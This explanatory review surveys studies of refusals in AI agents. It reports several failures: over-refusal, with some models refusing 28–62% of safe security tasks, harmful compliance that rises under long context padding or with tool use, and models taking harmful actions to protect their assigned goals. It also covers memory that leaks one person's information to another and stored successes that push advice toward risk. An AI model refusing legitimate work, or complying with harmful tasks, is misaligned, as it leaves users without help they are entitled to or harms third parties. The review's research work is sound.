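An agent may write almost the same sentence whether it stops because it judges the task harmful or because it thinks its context window is nearly full, but only the first is a refusal. Missing information or poor odds can lead a model to abstain or bet small, but refusing doesn't depend on either. A model asked to write a fraudulent email should decline even if it has every fact it needs and is certain the email would work, because the email would harm someone else.

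### Two kinds of error

A model can comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one, and a refusal rate measured only on harmful requests misses the second error. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, sort the runs of tool-using agents by what the agent did and what the rules allowed:

| | Agent acts | Agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| Action permitted | Safe completion | Over-refusal |
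| Action prohibited | Unsafe completion | Correct refusal |

A fifth outcome, indeterminate, covers runs cut short by a technical failure. As Asif and colleagues point out, an agent that refuses whenever it is uncertain will seldom do harm but will be useless for legitimate work. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also measures harmful compliance and refusal of legitimate requests together.

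Over-refusal is common in current models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on computer-security tasks. Experts had rated some of the tasks by how much a correct answer would help an attacker. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Such refusals can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was responding to a break-in in July 2026, leading models refused to help with its defence, and it switched to open ones.

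A low rate of harmful actions can also reflect a lack of competence. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reports that models took the harmful action in 45.3% of cases when the prompt stated both the facts and the action. The rate fell to 25.4% when the models had to work out the action themselves, and to 2.8% when they also had to find the facts in a mailbox. The last figure alone doesn't distinguish mailbox runs in which the models refused from those in which they neither refused nor took the harmful action.

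### Refusals under padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested whether length alone changes refusals. They used AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks that require several steps with simulated tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. One judge model labelled refusals, and a separate rubric scored how much of each task the agent completed. These are the results with random tokens placed after the task:

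| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the window's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high | Stable to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

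Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives it as about 10%, but the results section reports that the rate halved, which would leave it near 40%. Refusals fell substantially in either case.

The experiment is small. Hadeliya and colleagues tested four models, none from the Claude family, on 44 tasks, so 5% is about two tasks and 40% is about 18. They used only the easiest version of each task, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. They reached the models through outside services, which may apply their own safety filters.

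The other kinds of padding were passages of fiction, articles related to the type of harm, and descriptions of other tasks that the model was told to ignore. GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks most often with fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. The result for other tasks is hard to interpret because some of them were themselves harmful, and the model may have reacted to them. Padding placed before the task reduced performance more slowly than padding placed after it. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that distance between the evidence and the point where it is used lowers performance by itself.

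### Judgement or confusion

GPT-4.1-nano may have refused more because it judged the same tasks more harshly, or because it lost track of them and produced replies that the judge counted as refusals. Its scores help to separate these explanations. The share of harmful tasks that it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, which by itself would lower its score on harmful tasks by a little over a third. The score actually fell by about two thirds. On the tasks it still attempted, it therefore earned only about half as much as before:

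(1/3) ÷ (60/95) ≈ 0.53.

Its score on harmless tasks also halved. The calculation is rough because it ignores refusals of harmless tasks and the partial credit an agent could earn before refusing. But it suggests that padding reduced the model's ability about equally on both kinds of task, and that the additional refusals came on top of this loss.

Confusion is a more likely explanation than caution for at least some of those refusals. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, although its ability had fallen further. If longer contexts made the model more cautious, it should have refused more often. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

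Grok's lower refusal rate did not make it more dangerous in this test, because its score on harmful tasks also fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, leaving it hardly able to carry them out. DeepSeek's result is smaller but more worrying. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks, and even at the longest padding it had lost little ability on harmless ones.

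A small share of refusals came after the agent had already used a tool, and this share grew with longer padding, especially for Grok. This timing matters because an agent that refuses at the third step may already have done part of the harm.

A model can also recognise harm and still not refuse. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) found that eight open models refused less often when they could act through tools, although their internal activity still clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Tool access apparently left the models' estimate of harm intact but raised the level of estimated harm needed to produce a refusal. In the stopping game, this is closer to a change in the player's attitude than to a mistake about the odds.

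A long run may weaken that link further by making the original request less prominent. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), models that read images refused less often as the number of tool calls grew. Showing them the original request again before the final decision increased refusals in every model and test. This supports dilution as an explanation, though the reminder also gave the models a second chance to consider the request.

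### Histories that make agents safer

A longer history can also make models act more safely. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) tested seven open models by having them complete up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance, before receiving one of 400 harmful requests. All seven acted safely more often after 20 tasks than at the start of a session. The increase ranged from 9 percentage points for the largest Gemma model, which acted safely 83% of the time at the start, to 52 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 6%.

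This time the models could still use tools competently. A real history of completed tasks changed their scores on two separate tests of ordinary tool use by between −4 and +8 points.

That check matters because other histories made the agent safer but less useful. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier work with short, agreeable replies, Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate on AgentHarm rose from 35% to 91%, but its score on one of the ordinary tests fell from 78% to 50%. Sun and colleagues think the model learned from the altered record to answer in plain text instead of using its tools, which would also keep it from misusing them. This history would have looked like a success if the researchers had measured only safety.

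The researchers also replaced both sides of the history with random text, which is closer to Hadeliya and colleagues' padding. Llama-3.3-70B's safety rate then rose by only 12 points, compared with 38 after real tasks, and Qwen3-30B's fell by 2 instead of rising by 20. Qwen3.5-9B was an exception and gained more from random text (24 points) than from real tasks (14). For most models, then, the content of the history mattered more than its presence. Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary requests strengthen the model's role as a responsible agent, but they didn't test this directly.

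### Memory carried between tasks

Many assistants store notes from earlier tasks and put some of them back into context when a new task seems related. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether this makes an agent less safe when nobody is trying to mislead it. Its agents were office assistants for a medical practice, a university registrar and employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The first two had about 4,000 invented messages each, and the third used real emails.

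Most of the failures they looked for concern withholding information rather than refusing a task. In one example, an assistant had stored two emails about severance pay, offering £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. Its memory merged them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither email.

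Counting such failures over time would be misleading because the messages also change. Enron's emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse, and violations increased even for an assistant without memory. The researchers therefore gave each assistant the same 40 test messages after every 200 past interactions, without adding the tests to its memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the same model's reply without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

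The researchers compared eight memory designs. Some kept everything, some kept only recent messages, and others searched the whole past or stored summaries. In the two invented offices, designs that searched widely and kept items for a long time led to more violations caused by memory as past interactions accumulated, reaching about 30–50% of test messages. The rate for the design limited to recent messages stayed roughly flat, often at 10–20%. Rates were lower for the Enron mailboxes, but the trend and the ranking of the designs were similar.

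The researchers used test messages that had already caused a violation with at least one design in a pilot run, so these rates don't estimate how often deployed assistants fail. With randomly chosen messages, the rates were lower but still rose.

The judge model also overcounted violations. Human reviewers checked 855 pairs of replies and confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory, though they found none that it had missed. For the registrar, they confirmed just 29%. The judge wrongly flagged 112 replies written with memory but only 35 written without it, so its false alarms may also have become more frequent as the assistants retrieved more. If so, they could have contributed to the upward trend, which Al-Tawaha and colleagues rule out by arguing that the errors raise every rate equally.

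#### Content, order and amount

The researchers shuffled the past interactions to test whether their order mattered. The upward trend largely persisted when they reordered blocks of 50, and several designs still showed it when every message was shuffled separately. A design that stores items in a tree became much safer when fully shuffled, so order matters for some systems. The researchers conclude that accumulated content is the main cause of the trend.

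Shuffling rules out order as the main cause, but it can't separate the effect of content from that of amount because the amount of history stays the same. The comparison between designs is more informative, since the assistant limited to recent messages had had as many interactions as the others, yet its risk hardly rose. The number of past interactions alone therefore isn't enough to cause harm. The risk depends on which of them are brought back into the context, and a larger store contains more items that resemble the current message but belong to someone else.

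A second experiment came closer to testing the effect of the amount of context. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding agents up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about unrelated work, then asked them to repeat a routine that could expose passwords. They kept the agent's own note about the routine the same throughout. Violations rose with the amount of other notes in all seven combinations of model and program, least for Claude Opus 4.6 and most for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10% (two of 20 test tasks) with one program and reached 30% (six of 20) with the other.

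The researchers offer two explanations. The extra notes may dilute the model's attention to safety instructions, or they may make handling passwords seem routine, since many of the notes concern services and settings. Adding gardening text of the same length instead would help distinguish between these explanations. No agent in the experiment flagged the unsafe behaviour, so there was no sign that any of them knowingly accepted a risk.

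A monitor that checked retrieved items before the assistant replied caught 97% of the violations in the medical office and 98% in the registrar's office. But judging from its overall scores, about half or more of its warnings were false. Withholding memory after every warning would therefore make the assistant safer partly by making it less useful, as over-refusal does.

### Remembered successes

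Memory that contains only good outcomes can also make advice bolder. Suppose an investment gains 30% half the time and loses 40% the other half, for an average loss of 5%. An adviser whose records contain only the gains will estimate a return of +30%. It may recommend the investment because its evidence is biased, even if it has no unusual tolerance for risk.

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "success-only recall" in *MemEvoBench*. In one of their examples, a user who has sat through market falls without selling asks about a fund that triples the movements of an American stock index. The assistant replies that the fund could suit the user's investing discipline. It treats the user's past calm as proof that they can afford large losses, and doesn't warn that a 10% one-day fall in the index would cost the fund about 30%.

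The benchmark has 108 questions of this kind across seven fields, including health, finance and food safety. Each comes with a memory that mixes correct entries with misleading ones. An answer counts as unsafe if it encourages the risk, leaves out the needed warning or is too confident. These are the percentages of unsafe answers in the first round, for the three models that the researchers also tested without memory:

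| Model | No memory | Memory | Memory, told to check it | Memory, able to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 85.2 | 72.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6 | 84.2 | 64.8 | 43.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3 | 67.0 | 46.0 | 19.0 |

Misleading memory clearly made the answers less safe, but the size of the effect reflects how the benchmark was built. The researchers wrote the memories to mislead and phrased the questions persuasively. They didn't test an equally long but accurate memory, so the table measures the effect of bad content rather than of memory in general. In the last column, the models could both correct entries and search the web, so we can't attribute the improvement to correction alone.

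Each test continued for two more rounds, with the model's answers added to the memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. By the third round, GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 78% of the questions with this feedback and 59% without it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 80% and 55%. Like the selective investment record, the feedback gives the model evidence that boldness works and caution fails.

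A rise from one round to the next is weaker evidence because the questions changed. Qwen3-32B's unsafe answers rose from 50.5% to 71.7% between the first two rounds even without memory. In a separate set of tasks with tools, its rate rose from 77.1% to 89.2% over three rounds with memory, and from 78.3% to 89.2% without it.
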